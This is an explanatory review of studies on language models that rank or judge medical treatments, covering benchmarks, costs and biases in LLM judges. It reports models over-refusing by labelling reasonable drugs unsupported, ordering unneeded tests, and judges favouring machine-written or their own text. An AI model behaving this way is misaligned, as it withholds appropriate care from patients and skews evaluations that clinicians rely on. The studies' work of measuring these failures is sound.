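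Past decisions are an easier reference to obtain, since every hospital has them on file. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (de Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026) started from the treatments that oncologists at a private Brazilian clinic had chosen for 72 patients. A model then drafted 1,147 scoring criteria from those decisions and from published evidence. Such records show which treatment the patient had, but rarely how the doctor would have ranked the others. They can also reflect things that have little to do with a treatment's merit, such as what the clinic could offer that month.

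Guidelines are based on reviews of the evidence, but they often list acceptable treatments without ranking them. NICE offers the prostate patient all three of his treatments, so any ranking of the three would comply. Guidelines also disagree with one another. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained HCC-STAR, a language model that ranks treatments for a common liver cancer. In *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, they replaced one published set of transplant criteria in the prompt with another, and the model ranked transplantation higher for the same patient with the same medical details.

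Patient outcomes are the measure closest to what people care about, but each patient gets only one course of treatment, so his record can't show how he would have fared on the others. Cui and colleagues tried to estimate these missing outcomes. If a patient had not received the treatment HCC-STAR recommended, they assigned him the survival time of a randomly drawn patient who had. Median survival estimated this way was 51 months for HCC-STAR's recommendations, compared with 29 and 32 months for those of two sets of guidelines.

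These figures could be badly wrong. Surgeons tend to operate on fitter patients, so using those patients' survival times to predict how frail patients would do makes surgery look better than it is. A model could raise the estimated survival for its recommendations just by recommending more surgery. Cui and colleagues warn of this problem and say that their figures are not causal. ProtecT avoided it by assigning treatments at random, but a trial gives average results for groups of men, and the best ranking of treatments for one man may differ from the ranking for the group.

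### Ranking given options and proposing new ones

The studies also give the models different tasks. Wu and colleagues and Cui and colleagues give a model options to rank. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026), models rate a fixed list of services. *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows a model one existing recommendation at a time and asks whether the evidence supports it. In the remaining studies, including the Brazilian one, models write their own treatment plans.

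| Models tested | Task | Cases | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoMMa | Rank given options | 20 test cases from tumour boards | Physicians' preferences |
| Seven general models | Rate given options from 1 to 5 | 2 invented patients, each at a long and a short visit | Physicians' ratings and estimated life-years |
| HCC-STAR | Score a fixed menu from 0 to 1 | 60 liver-cancer cases | Specialists' consensus |
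| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Label one recommendation | 500 invented lung-cancer cases | Labels set by written definitions |
| Five models from three companies | Write a plan | 72 breast-cancer cases | Criteria drawn from oncologists' decisions |
| Three chatbots | Write a plan | 35 invented endometrial-cancer cases | Two specialists' reading of a guideline |
| 24 AI systems | Write a plan | 200 visits | The treating physician's plan |

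Only the first three rows resemble the prostate doctor's task. A model that writes its own plan can leave out the best treatment or add unnecessary tests, which a model judging a fixed list can't do. A poor result for a plan-writing model therefore doesn't show that the same model would rank treatments badly.

### Options from tumour boards

Wu and colleagues call their collection of tumour-board cases TumorBoardRank. The cases average about three pairs of options each, the number that a list of three options produces. The researchers split the 93 cases by date, using 73 to train CoMMa and 20 to test it.

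CoMMa divides each patient's record into a basic profile, clinical tests and treatment history. A language model converts each part into numbers, and small trained networks turn these into scores. Another network sets how much each part counts for that patient. In one case that Wu and colleagues examine, it gave more weight to the tests and treatment history than to the basic profile.

With Gemma 4 as the underlying model, CoMMa did better than both Gemma 4 working alone from the whole record and AI-Hospital, a system in which several model "doctors" confer. It led on all three measures: picking the physicians' top option, reproducing their whole order, and ordering pairs as they did. Random guessing among three options would get the top one right a third of the time, each pair half the time, and the whole order a sixth of the time.

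Twenty test cases are too few to show how large the lead is. A single case moves the top-option score by five percentage points. If a system got 14 of the 20 right, or 70%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 85%. Wu and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds, which measures variation between runs but not between patients.

The same researchers report more detailed figures for 116 liver-cancer patients and eight treatments, using the tumour board's recommendation as the reference. With Llama 3.1 as the underlying model, a single model was 69.0% accurate and CoMMa was 79.5% accurate. They also prompted GPT-4.1 with examples, without training it, and it reached 78.4%, higher than CoMMa with either of the other two underlying models. A hospital might therefore do nearly as well as CoMMa's best result by prompting a stronger model.

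These figures don't measure how well a system ranks treatments for one patient. The researchers calculated accuracy separately for each treatment and averaged the results, so a system gets credit for "no" answers on treatments the board rarely recommends. They also report AUC, which compares patients rather than treatments. It is the chance that a system scores a treatment higher for a patient to whom the board recommended it than for a patient to whom the board didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, the single Llama model scored 0.590, and CoMMa scored 0.711.

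### Preventive care and life-years

Avnat and colleagues checked ratings against two references. They started with a 2017 survey of 137 physicians about two invented patients, a woman of 50 and a man of 45. Both smoked and had obesity, high blood pressure and high cholesterol, and the woman also had diabetes. The physicians rated 13 preventive services for her and 12 for him, from 1 ("definitely do not discuss") to 5 ("definitely discuss"). They gave ratings for a 40-minute visit and for a short visit with five minutes for prevention.

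Seven models each answered the same survey 137 times, each time in the role of a physician with a different age, sex and experience. The models' rankings of the services had an average Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the physicians' rankings. The models matched the physicians best where the physicians agreed with each other. When at least three-quarters of the physicians, or at most a quarter, rated a service 4 or 5, the models reproduced that pattern 94% of the time. They did so only 21% of the time when the physicians were more evenly split.

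The models' ratings also varied much less than the physicians', even across the 137 roles. Here too, a judge's consistency does not show that physicians would agree with it.

For the second reference, the researchers used published estimates of how many years of life each service would add for each patient. This matters because physicians tend to give too little priority to lifestyle changes, which have large benefits. A judge that matched physicians perfectly would repeat this mistake and still get a perfect score against their consensus. The models gave lifestyle changes even less priority. At the short visits, 38% of physicians gave a high rating to the lifestyle services on which physicians were divided, such as diet and exercise, compared with 8.8% of simulated physicians.

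The two references, physician consensus and life-years, can lead to opposite judgments of the same model. For the man's short visit, GPT-4.1 mini had the study's lowest correlation with physicians, 0.48, but the services it prioritised were worth a median of 2.43 life-years each, well above the physicians' result.

Life-years per service is also a flawed measure, because it favours short lists. Suppose help with quitting smoking would add three years and a vaccine half a year. A model that chooses only the first scores 3.0 per service, and one that chooses both scores 1.75, although the second list does the patient more good. In the study, models that prioritised fewer services scored higher. The life-years are also estimates, and they don't account for how a patient feels about spending a visit on his weight.

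Avnat and colleagues also gave the models the physicians' average ratings and asked them to improve the ratings. When the prompt stated the length of the visit, the revisions typically added 0.08 life-years per service at the woman's long visit and 0.24 at the man's. At the short visits, where the order mattered most, the revisions typically lost 0.23 for the woman and 0.04 for the man. With only two patients, the study can't show whether this pattern holds more widely.

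### First choice and top three in liver cancer

HCC-STAR gives each treatment on a fixed list a score from 0 to 1, then ranks the treatments by score. The list includes surgery, ablation (destroying the tumour in place), transplantation, drugs and palliative care. Cui and colleagues trained it on Chinese guidelines and on synthetic patient records built from an American cancer registry. They rewarded it for extracting the right facts from a record and for ranking the treatments well.

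Senior specialists chose 60 real cases, including borderline ones, to cover early and advanced disease. A panel of three specialists set the reference standard. Three residents and four attending physicians, who had more experience, worked through the same cases.

| | Right on first choice | Right within top two | Right within top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCC-STAR | 79.2% | 88.3% | 98.3% |
| Attending physicians | 66.7% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
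| Residents | 63.3% | 72.5% | 72.5% |

HCC-STAR got 79.2% of first choices right, compared with 70.0% for the best general model. This lead is uncertain because the test had only 60 cases, and the 95% interval around HCC-STAR's score runs from about 67% to 88%. The general models tested on these cases, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model, are also old by now.

Cui and colleagues define "right within the top three" in two ways. Under the first definition, a case counts as right if any treatment the specialists accepted is among the model's first three. The second gives partial credit according to how closely the two orders match. Only the first fits the results, because under the second a case with a wrong first choice gets at most two-thirds credit. With about a fifth of first choices wrong, the average could not exceed about 93%.

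The 98.3% therefore means that an acceptable treatment appeared in the top three in 59 of the 60 cases, though the other two treatments could have been poor. The test is also fairly easy to pass, because three treatments drawn at random from a menu of eight would include an acceptable one 37.5% of the time if only one were acceptable, and 64% of the time if two were. The residents' score didn't rise between the top two and the top three, perhaps because they seldom named a third treatment.

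Still, the gap between 79.2% and 98.3% is a good argument for showing doctors a list. HCC-STAR's first choice was wrong in about 12 cases, but in all but one of them its second or third choice was acceptable. A doctor who saw all three might have found the acceptable treatment, provided that she knew enough to overrule the model's ranking.

Top-three accuracy depends on how many options are available. The prostate doctor has only three, so a list of three always contains the right one, however bad the judge is. For her, all the useful information is in the order, the scores on each criterion and the reasons. A hospital that reports top-three accuracy should also report how many options were available and how many of them the experts accepted.

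### Labelling recommendations as supported or not

Before ranking options, a judge could check whether each one is reasonable at all. Ashrafi and colleagues tested this on 500 invented patients with lung cancer, each with a proposed drug. The cases imitate those of a molecular tumour board, which matches drugs to the mutations in a tumour. The model had to choose one of four labels:

| Label | Meaning |
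|---|---|
| Supported | The drug suits the mutation and the patient |
| Partially supported | The drug suits the mutation, but something about the patient needs an oncologist's review |
| Unsupported | The evidence doesn't support the drug for this mutation or cancer |
| Insufficient information | The record lacks a fact needed to decide |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, each tested with four prompts, rarely approved an unsupported drug, with a rate of 2.2% at worst. But they almost never used the "partially supported" label, even though the prompts defined it. That label was the right answer in 60 cases, mostly because the patient was very frail or had already had many treatments. The models missed 83.3% to 100% of these cases, depending on the model and prompt.

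Ashrafi and colleagues call this failure over-refusal, but the term covers only part of it. With a checklist prompt, GPT-4o labelled 29 of the 60 drugs unsupported, rejecting reasonable treatments, and the other 31 supported, approving them without the necessary caution. A judge that did this would make a ranking worse by removing some options that need only a caveat and keeping others without one. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may handle the label better.

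The researchers also wrote a rule-based program that doesn't use a language model. It missed only 6.7% of the partially supported cases and labelled 91.2% of all cases correctly. The comparison favours the program, because its rules and the benchmark's labels come from the same design. When the researchers removed evidence on five mutation profiles from its database, its accuracy on the affected cases fell to 47.9%, mostly because it returned "insufficient information". But one of its rules, which flags very frail patients, raised overall accuracy from 80.0% to 91.2%, and a hospital could easily add such a rule to a judge.

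#### Two oncologists, two answer keys

Two oncologists labelled 50 of the cases without seeing the benchmark's labels. One matched all 50 and the other matched 34, for a kappa of 0.553, so asking only the first would have missed the disagreement.

Most of the second oncologist's 16 disagreements were differences of judgment rather than careless mistakes. Seven were about missing information. The first oncologist followed the written definitions and refused to judge a drug without knowing the patient's fitness and earlier treatment, while the second thought knowing the mutation was enough. Three more involved a drug that regulators had approved but that was arguably not the best choice, and two were about whether a frail patient could tolerate a particular drug.

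The second oncologist matched 19 of the 20 "unsupported" labels. This suggests testing a judge of treatments strictly on options that should be ruled out, since experts largely agree on those. For the order of the remaining options, the hospital should collect several experts' rankings and check whether the judge's order falls within their range.

### Models that write their own plans

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Head-to-Head Benchmarking of Three LLMs in Endometrial Cancer Decision-Making* (2026) reports a study by Emanuele Perrone, Giuseppe Parisi and colleagues in *JCO Clinical Cancer Informatics*. Three chatbots recommended treatment after surgery for 35 invented patients with cancer of the womb lining. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fully matched the reference in 65.7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8.6% and GPT-5.3 Instant in 2.9%. A full match required the right cancer stage and risk group as well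 as the right treatment, so the share of cases without a full match overstates how often the treatment itself was wrong. The rates of major safety problems are more informative, at 22.9% for Gemini, 54.3% for Claude and 48.6% for GPT.

The researchers then took 12 cases that all three models had failed and gave the models the full guideline. Unsafe recommendations fell from 8 to 0 for Gemini and from 10 to 4 for Claude, but stayed at 5 for GPT-5.3 Instant. This is another reason to put the evidence in the prompt, although some improvement was likely on a second attempt because the researchers had picked cases the models got wrong.

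Search tools are a less dependable remedy. In the Brazilian breast-cancer study, they improved some models' results and worsened others'. The best system, built on Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.594 out of 1. An oncologist who reviewed answers from a leading system still found missing treatments, outdated claims and overconfidence.

#### The cost of the recommended care

Models that write their own plans also tend to order too much. In a study published in *NEJM AI* in October 2026, Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues gave AI systems the notes from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits, then priced the systems' and the treating physicians' orders at 2026 Medicare rates. The systems' plans cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the physicians' plans, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026).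 Systems built for medicine ordered no more sparingly than general ones.

TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) reports that the 20 general-purpose models' average costs ranged from $209 to $599 per visit. Tests accounted for $176 of the models' average cost and $71 of the physicians', and this $105 difference made up about half of the total cost gap. Physicians ordered no tests at 66.5% of visits, and the models added tests at 45% to 79% of those visits, depending on the model. The added tests were usually routine blood tests.

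The physicians' plans are an imperfect reference here as well. If a doctor ordered a test without recording it in the note, the study would have missed its cost. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans included something that guidelines recommend but the physician had left out, so not all of the extra spending was wasted.

A judge that only ranks a doctor's list can't add a blood panel to it, which removes the main source of the excess. It could still rank the more expensive options too high, so the doctor could add low cost as a criterion with its own weight. Suppose the judge scores "no tests today" 5 for benefit and 10 for low cost, and scores a blood panel 7 for benefit and 6 for low cost. With weights of 0.8 for benefit and 0.2 for low cost, the panel ranks first, with 6.8 against 6.0. Raising the weight of low cost to 0.4 and lowering that of benefit to 0.6 puts "no tests today" first, with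 7.0 against 6.6.

Such a weight is more reliable than prompting the model to save money, because it applies after the model has scored the options and doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. In the *NEJM AI* study, prompts to save money narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The weight works only if the options include "no tests today". If a doctor lists only the tests she is considering, the model will rank only those tests.

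A cost criterion also can't correct an inflated estimate of benefit. If the panel's benefit score should have been 5 instead of 7, the panel should not rank first, whatever the weight on cost. A hospital could hide the error by weighting cost more heavily, but that would also lower the scores of expensive tests that other patients need. It would do better to compare the judge's benefit scores with evidence on how often such tests change a patient's treatment.

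## Biases in the scores and ways to correct them

A judge that overrates one blood panel may simply have made a mistake. If it overrates every option with a long description, the mistake is systematic, and averaging over more patients won't remove it. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) say a judge makes an error when it lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess an answer, for example when it doesn't know how often surgery causes leakage. It has a bias when something irrelevant to the task changes its verdict, as when it prefers surgery because surgery comes first in the prompt.

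A doctor can test a model for bias without knowing which option is better, by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two treatments, and asking again. If the verdict changes, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, as Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*.

### An audit of judges on hospital documents

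Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested judges on documents from a German university hospital. They published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 as *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*. The study used four sets of documents that experts had already assessed:

| Documents | Format | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of 105 radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Pointwise, seven criteria | Three or four clinicians |
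| 97 summaries of nursing notes | Pointwise, ten criteria | At least four raters |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a person and one by a model | Pairwise, five criteria | Four clinicians |
| 710 sections of letters explaining tumour-board results to patients | Pass or fail | Two oncologists |

The judges were six open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers. One of them, MedGemma, has extra medical training. The researchers tried three prompts: the criteria alone, the criteria with the rules from the human raters' training, and the criteria with example judgments. In a fourth set-up, three of the models voted as a jury. The researchers ran every judgment three times.

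The researchers tested what would change if a hospital replaced its experts with a language model, using for each format a judge that had matched the experts well. On the pointwise summaries, the judge's rating differed from the experts' consensus 57.2% of the time. In the pairwise comparisons, the judge changed the winner 41.7% of the time. In the patient letters, the judge missed 10.2% of the errors that the oncologists had called major or critical.

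Moving from 4 to 5 on a five-point scale counts as a changed rating, so many of the changes may have been small. But they didn't cancel out. On the report summaries, the judge overrated succinctness by an average of 1.31 points and accuracy by 0.66. On the nursing summaries, it underrated thoroughness by 1.05. The judge with the low miss rate on the letters also flagged many sections in which the oncologists had found no serious error. MedGemma, given the written rules, found only 13% of the serious errors. The pairwise figure is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 27% to 58%.

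Pakull and colleagues also conclude that the judges diverged most from the experts where the experts were unanimous. That result depends partly on their measure, which compares the spread of the judge's ratings with that of the experts' ratings and heavily penalises any departure from a unanimous verdict. The judges' average error in points was slightly smaller on those items than on the others.

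The audit covers documents from one hospital, and none of its judges ranked treatments. It also leaves out the strongest closed models, because European privacy law restricts sending patient records to outside companies.

### Position

When Pakull and colleagues swapped the order of the discharge summaries, the judges reversed 17% to 34% of their verdicts, and MedGemma reversed the most. More capable models can also be unstable, especially on long texts. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset.

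The favoured position varies. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that most judges favoured the first answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the summary shown second in both orders 794 times and the one shown first in both orders only once.

Zarei and colleagues found that the layout of the prompt can change which position a judge favours when it compares two summaries of a newspaper article. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second for 1%. When the article came last, these figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. If the same bias affects comparisons of treatments, moving the patient's record from the top of the prompt to the bottom could change which treatment the judge favours.

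A judge can also reverse its verdicts often without favouring either position overall. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures position bias as how far the first answer's win rate is from 50%. Across 21 judges, this difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. In one of Zarei and colleagues' layouts, GPT-OSS-120b reversed its verdict on 23.7% of pairs, but it would score only 0.5 on this measure because its reversals went almost equally in both directions. A doctor choosing a judge should therefore ask how often it reverses its verdicts.

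*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had judges compare texts that people had already graded, and found position bias mostly between texts with similar grades. This suggests that position bias could also affect a ranking of three defensible treatments, which may be similarly close in quality.

#### Judging in both orders

The usual correction is to run each comparison twice, with the options swapped. If the same treatment wins both times, the software records a win. If the winner changes, it records a tie. These verdicts are invented:

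| Pair | Winner in the order shown | Winner in the reverse order | Recorded as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance, surgery | Surveillance | Surveillance | Win for surveillance |
| Surveillance, radiotherapy | Surveillance | Radiotherapy | Tie |
| Radiotherapy, surgery | Radiotherapy | Surgery | Tie |

In both ties, the judge chose whichever treatment came first, so its choice was stable in only one pair. Counting each tie as half a win gives surveillance 1.5 wins, radiotherapy 1 and surgery 0.5, which looks like a complete ranking even though two of the three comparisons were ties.

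*WARP* (2026) used this method with five judges from different companies. When the judges committed to a preference, they agreed on its direction 85% to 100% of the time, although that doesn't show they were right.

Swapping the order of the options doesn't catch every unreliable verdict. A judge that picked at random between two treatments would still name the same one in both orders half the time, so a judge whose verdicts vary between runs needs several runs in each order.

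When Zarei and colleagues let the judge declare a tie by adding an "equal" option to a plain comparison, its verdicts became less consistent between presentation orders in six of eight settings. The option reliably improved consistency only when the judge first analyzed the summaries in writing on each criterion. Together, the two changes reduced disagreement between orders by 44% to 65%. The researchers had no human verdicts to compare with, so they can't say whether accuracy also improved.

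Pointwise scoring avoids bias from the order of the treatments, but the rubric still lists its scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests a correction that rotates this list. For a five-point scale, the judge scores each item under ten orderings, which together put every score in every position equally often.

### Preference for machine-written text

A judge may favour its own writing, writing by related models, or machine-written text in general. Pakull and colleagues report that all six of their judges favoured the machine-written discharge summaries. Their statistical test is based on how the judges' choices changed when the human-written summary moved from first place to second. MedGemma switched to the machine-written summary in 32% of comparisons and to the human-written one in 2%.

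Position bias could produce the same pattern. A judge that always chooses the first text will switch from the human-written summary to the machine-written one when their order is reversed. Totals over both orders are better evidence because each summary comes first equally often. The experts preferred the machine-written summary in 7.4% of comparisons, and the best-matching judge preferred it in 33.7%. Guessing could explain part of that gap, because a judge that couldn't tell the summaries apart would choose the machine-written one half the time.

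MedGemma's results are harder to explain by guessing. It agreed with the experts' majority 54% of the time when the human-written summary came first and 30% when it came second. The average of 42% is below the 50% expected from guessing between two texts. Since the experts nearly always preferred the human-written summary, MedGemma probably favours machine-written text.

Self-preference seems less consistent. One of the audit's judges had written the summaries, but other judges switched towards them more often than it did. Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in GPT-OSS-120b, the only model they used as both writer and judge, but most judges of the German exam answers favoured their own answers.

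These biases matter when different writers describe the treatments. If a model drafts the paragraph on surgery and a radiotherapist writes the one on radiotherapy, the judge may respond to the writing rather than the treatment. Having the model copy a human style may not prevent this, because the audit's machine-written summaries already followed the format of the human ones. It's safer to have one writer describe all the treatments, or to give the judge a table of the same kinds of facts for each.

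### Length and style

Zarei and colleagues had four models summarise 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, then had four judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, although the average difference in length was only 13 or 14 words. This result alone doesn't prove bias, because a longer summary can contain more of the important facts.

The researchers then limited every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. Asking for a word count didn't work well, as GLM-4.5-Air came within 10% of the target only 7% of the time. So a program counted the words in each draft and sent it back with the count until the length was right. After this, the longer summary won 57% of comparisons and was about one word longer on average.

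The doctor can do the same by describing each treatment at similar length and under the same headings. She shouldn't cut a serious warning to make the lengths match. It would be better to add useful detail to the shorter descriptions.

Zhou and colleagues' test suite, JudgeBiasBench, covers 12 biases, including length and position. It starts with pairs of answers in which people preferred one. To test a bias of style, it adds an irrelevant attraction to the worse answer and removes it from the better one. The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

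bias sensitivity rate = correct verdicts that become wrong ÷ verdicts that were correct originally

If a judge is right about 400 pairs, and the changes make it wrong about 60 of those, the rate is 15%. Here are some results for three general-purpose models from 2025:

| What favours the worse answer | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 11.2% | 22.5% | 30.5% |
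| Attractive formatting | 22.1% | 17.6% | 13.7% |
| Citing an authority | 3.1% | 10.6% | 5.6% |
| Confident tone | 5.9% | 11.6% | 10.3% |
| A note that most people prefer it | 19.5% | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| All 12 biases, weighted average | 10.2% | 11.8% | 12.3% |

The effect of majority opinion is another reason to remove signs of colleagues' choices from the patient's record. Models built for judging aren't necessarily safer. Four of these had overall rates of 24% to 42%, though they were small, so their training may not be the cause.

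*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software from RAND, a research organisation, that builds tests like these for any judge. The software changes a text's layout, rewords it, lengthens it or repeats it unchanged, then checks whether the judge still gives the expected score. Dev and colleagues tried it on four judges and concluded that layout changes generally harmed reliability more than rewording did.

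Their figures for student essays don't support that conclusion well. After one kind of layout change, the judges gave the expected score on an average of 35% of essays, but they did so on only 37.5% of unchanged copies, so the layout change can explain little of the failure. Each test also used only ten essays. The software is still useful to a hospital that can test larger samples. The test with unchanged copies is the most important one to run, because the other results are hard to interpret without it.

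### Random variation and prompt wording

Pakull and colleagues found that repeated runs gave different pass-or-fail verdicts 6.5% to 10.3% of the time, depending on the model. Other clinical tasks show similar instability. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study in which a clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. The rate was 2.2% for decisions about intensive care and 17.9% for caution with controlled drugs.

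How often a judge changes its verdict on identical input is the baseline for every other bias test. If a judge changes 9% of its verdicts on identical input and 25% when two treatments swap places, the doctor should attribute only the difference, about 16 points, to position.

The effect of prompt wording is harder to predict. In the German audit, adding the raters' written rules increased the average scoring error of all six models, but in the psychotherapy study described earlier, detailed guidelines improved agreement. Pakull and colleagues suspect that the rules override what a model has already learned about words such as "thorough", but they didn't test this.

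Adding examples improved pairwise accuracy for all six models, by as much as 14.2 points. But in the search for errors in patient letters, examples raised one model's detection rate by 16.7 points and lowered another's by 14.8. No prompt improved results in all three formats for any model. A hospital therefore has to choose its prompt using labelled cases in the format it plans to use. It can also try rewording the prompt in a few ways that keep its meaning. If the ranking of treatments changes, the doctor should consider it unsettled.

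### The patient's background

The biases so far concern how the options are presented. A judge might also respond to who the patient is. Researchers test this by giving a model two versions of a case that differ only in the patient's race, sex, income or another background detail. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* explains that this design can show that the changed detail caused a difference in the model's response, but not why. Researchers must also rule out random variation between runs before concluding that the detail caused the difference.

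In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, and more often recommended no further tests for those with low incomes. They also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that these differences didn't match what doctors would recommend. Changing the prompt reduced the bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases.

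Young and Matthews got a different result for pain treatment. In November 2026 they tested 17 models in 24 configurations, using six cases of their own and, for most configurations, 50 written by a clinician. Each case appeared with patients of four races and two sexes. Some versions stated race and sex directly, while others suggested them through a name, in case explicit labels made the models answer more carefully.

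None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Ratings of pain severity were nearly identical across groups. The results for opioids were less precise, and the researchers' smaller first study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered much more. Depending on the model, the same white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

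The two studies are compatible because Young and Matthews tested newer models on one kind of decision and didn't vary income, housing or sexual orientation. They also cite a study of emergency triage in which homelessness, substance use and psychiatric history changed priority in harmful ways, while race, language and insurance did not. So a good result on race in one task doesn't show that a model is free of other biases.

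Some alarming bias figures may also include a lot of random variation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) added demographic phrases to medical questions and found different answers in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. Young and Matthews cite six models that changed their answers 2.5% to 23.7% of the time when given the same prompt twice. Without the same baseline for the models tested in *Beyond Accuracy*, the 20.3% can't be read as a measure of demographic bias.

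None of these studies had a judge rank a fixed list of treatments, so a hospital would have to run that test itself. It could take past patients' records, change one detail that shouldn't affect the decision, and count how often the top treatment changes compared with when the same record is rerun unaltered. JudgeBiasBench can't replace this test, because its race and gender cues describe the writer of an answer rather than a patient.

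The simplest correction is to remove irrelevant details, but some details are relevant to only one criterion. For example, a man without stable housing may find weeks of radiotherapy visits difficult, but his housing is irrelevant to how well radiation would control his cancer. If each criterion has its own prompt, the software can include his housing only when the judge scores practical burden.

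### Juries

A jury works well when its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong on 10% of comparisons, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%.

Now suppose that 6% of comparisons mislead all three judges, perhaps because the patient's record omits an important fact. Each judge is still wrong 10% of the time overall, and its other mistakes are independent of the other judges' mistakes. The majority is then wrong on about 6.5% of comparisons, and adding more judges of this kind could not reduce that below 6%.

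Kohli (2026) measured this effect in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences related to each other, such as whether one followed from the other. For each pair, 100 people had already given their answers. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the jury was worth:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

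The jury was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. If the judges had made independent errors, the jury should have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers. These were language tasks rather than medical ones, so the numbers may differ in a clinic. But the German audit also found no clear benefit from its jury, and the best jury of three in Dev and colleagues' study only matched the best single judge. The result was nearly the same on the German exam questions.

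Models from different companies aren't necessarily independent, because they may have learned from similar texts and respond to the same superficial features. If every model in a jury scores longer descriptions higher, the jury will too. In an extreme example, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 items on which an automated judge called Jev was confidently wrong according to the reference labels. A jury of three language models gave the same wrong answer on 82 of them. Some of those labels may be wrong, but if they are right, the jury would have caught almost none of Jev's errors.

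A jury can still cancel biases that point in different directions, such as one judge's preference for the first option and another's for the second. It also helps a hospital that doesn't know which judge is best, since a jury usually performs better than its average member. If the hospital has enough labelled cases to identify the best judge, running that judge with the options in both orders may be a better use of the same number of calls.

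### Recalibrating on expert scores

To correct scores that are consistently too high or too low, the hospital has the judge and experts score the same options for a sample of past patients. For each criterion, it calculates the average difference (judge minus expert), subtracts it from the judge's new scores and checks the corrected scores on other patients. If the difference is not the same for high and low scores, a method such as the isotonic regression in the South African study can correct them by different amounts.

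For a ranking, the hospital also needs to calculate the gap for each treatment, because a single correction for the whole criterion would miss differences between treatments. In the earlier example, the three treatments tied at 6.8 when preserved function had a weight of 0.3. If the judge overrates all three by one point on function, the correction lowers every total to 6.5 and the tie remains. If it overrates only surgery by one point, the correction lowers surgery to 6.5 and puts it last.

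If the gap between the judge's scores and the experts' typically varies by 1.5 points from patient to patient, the hospital needs expert labels for 36 patients to estimate the average gap to within about half a point. It needs that many for every treatment and criterion it wants to correct. Kohli cites a mathematical result showing that when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

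A correction may also fail on a different task. In the German audit, the judge overrated usefulness by 0.54 points on report summaries but underrated it by 0.21 points on nursing summaries. Subtracting 0.54 points from the nursing scores would have increased their error from 0.21 to 0.75 points. A hospital therefore shouldn't apply a correction for prostate treatments to breast cancer treatments without testing it on them first.

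### Abstaining when confidence is low

When a verdict is too uncertain to correct, the software can withhold it and pass the case to a person. Models rarely withhold verdicts unprompted. Judges in the German audit seldom declared a tie, and those grading German exam answers hardly ever declined to grade one. The software therefore needs a rule, such as withholding any verdict with a confidence below 0.85.

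To set the threshold, the hospital collects verdicts on cases that experts have labelled, along with the judge's confidence in each. The confidence can come from the probabilities the model gives its possible answers, or from how often its verdict stays the same across runs and orders. The hospital then calculates the error rate above each possible threshold. Coverage is the share of cases on which the judge still gives a verdict. In this invented example, the judge has made 1,000 comparisons:

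| Minimum confidence | Verdicts given (coverage) | Wrong verdicts | Error rate | Cases passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 (100%) | 126 | 12.6% | 0 |
| 0.70 | 900 (90%) | 86 | 9.6% | 100 |
| 0.85 | 700 (70%) | 42 | 6.0% | 300 |
| 0.95 | 400 (40%) | 12 | 3.0% | 600 |

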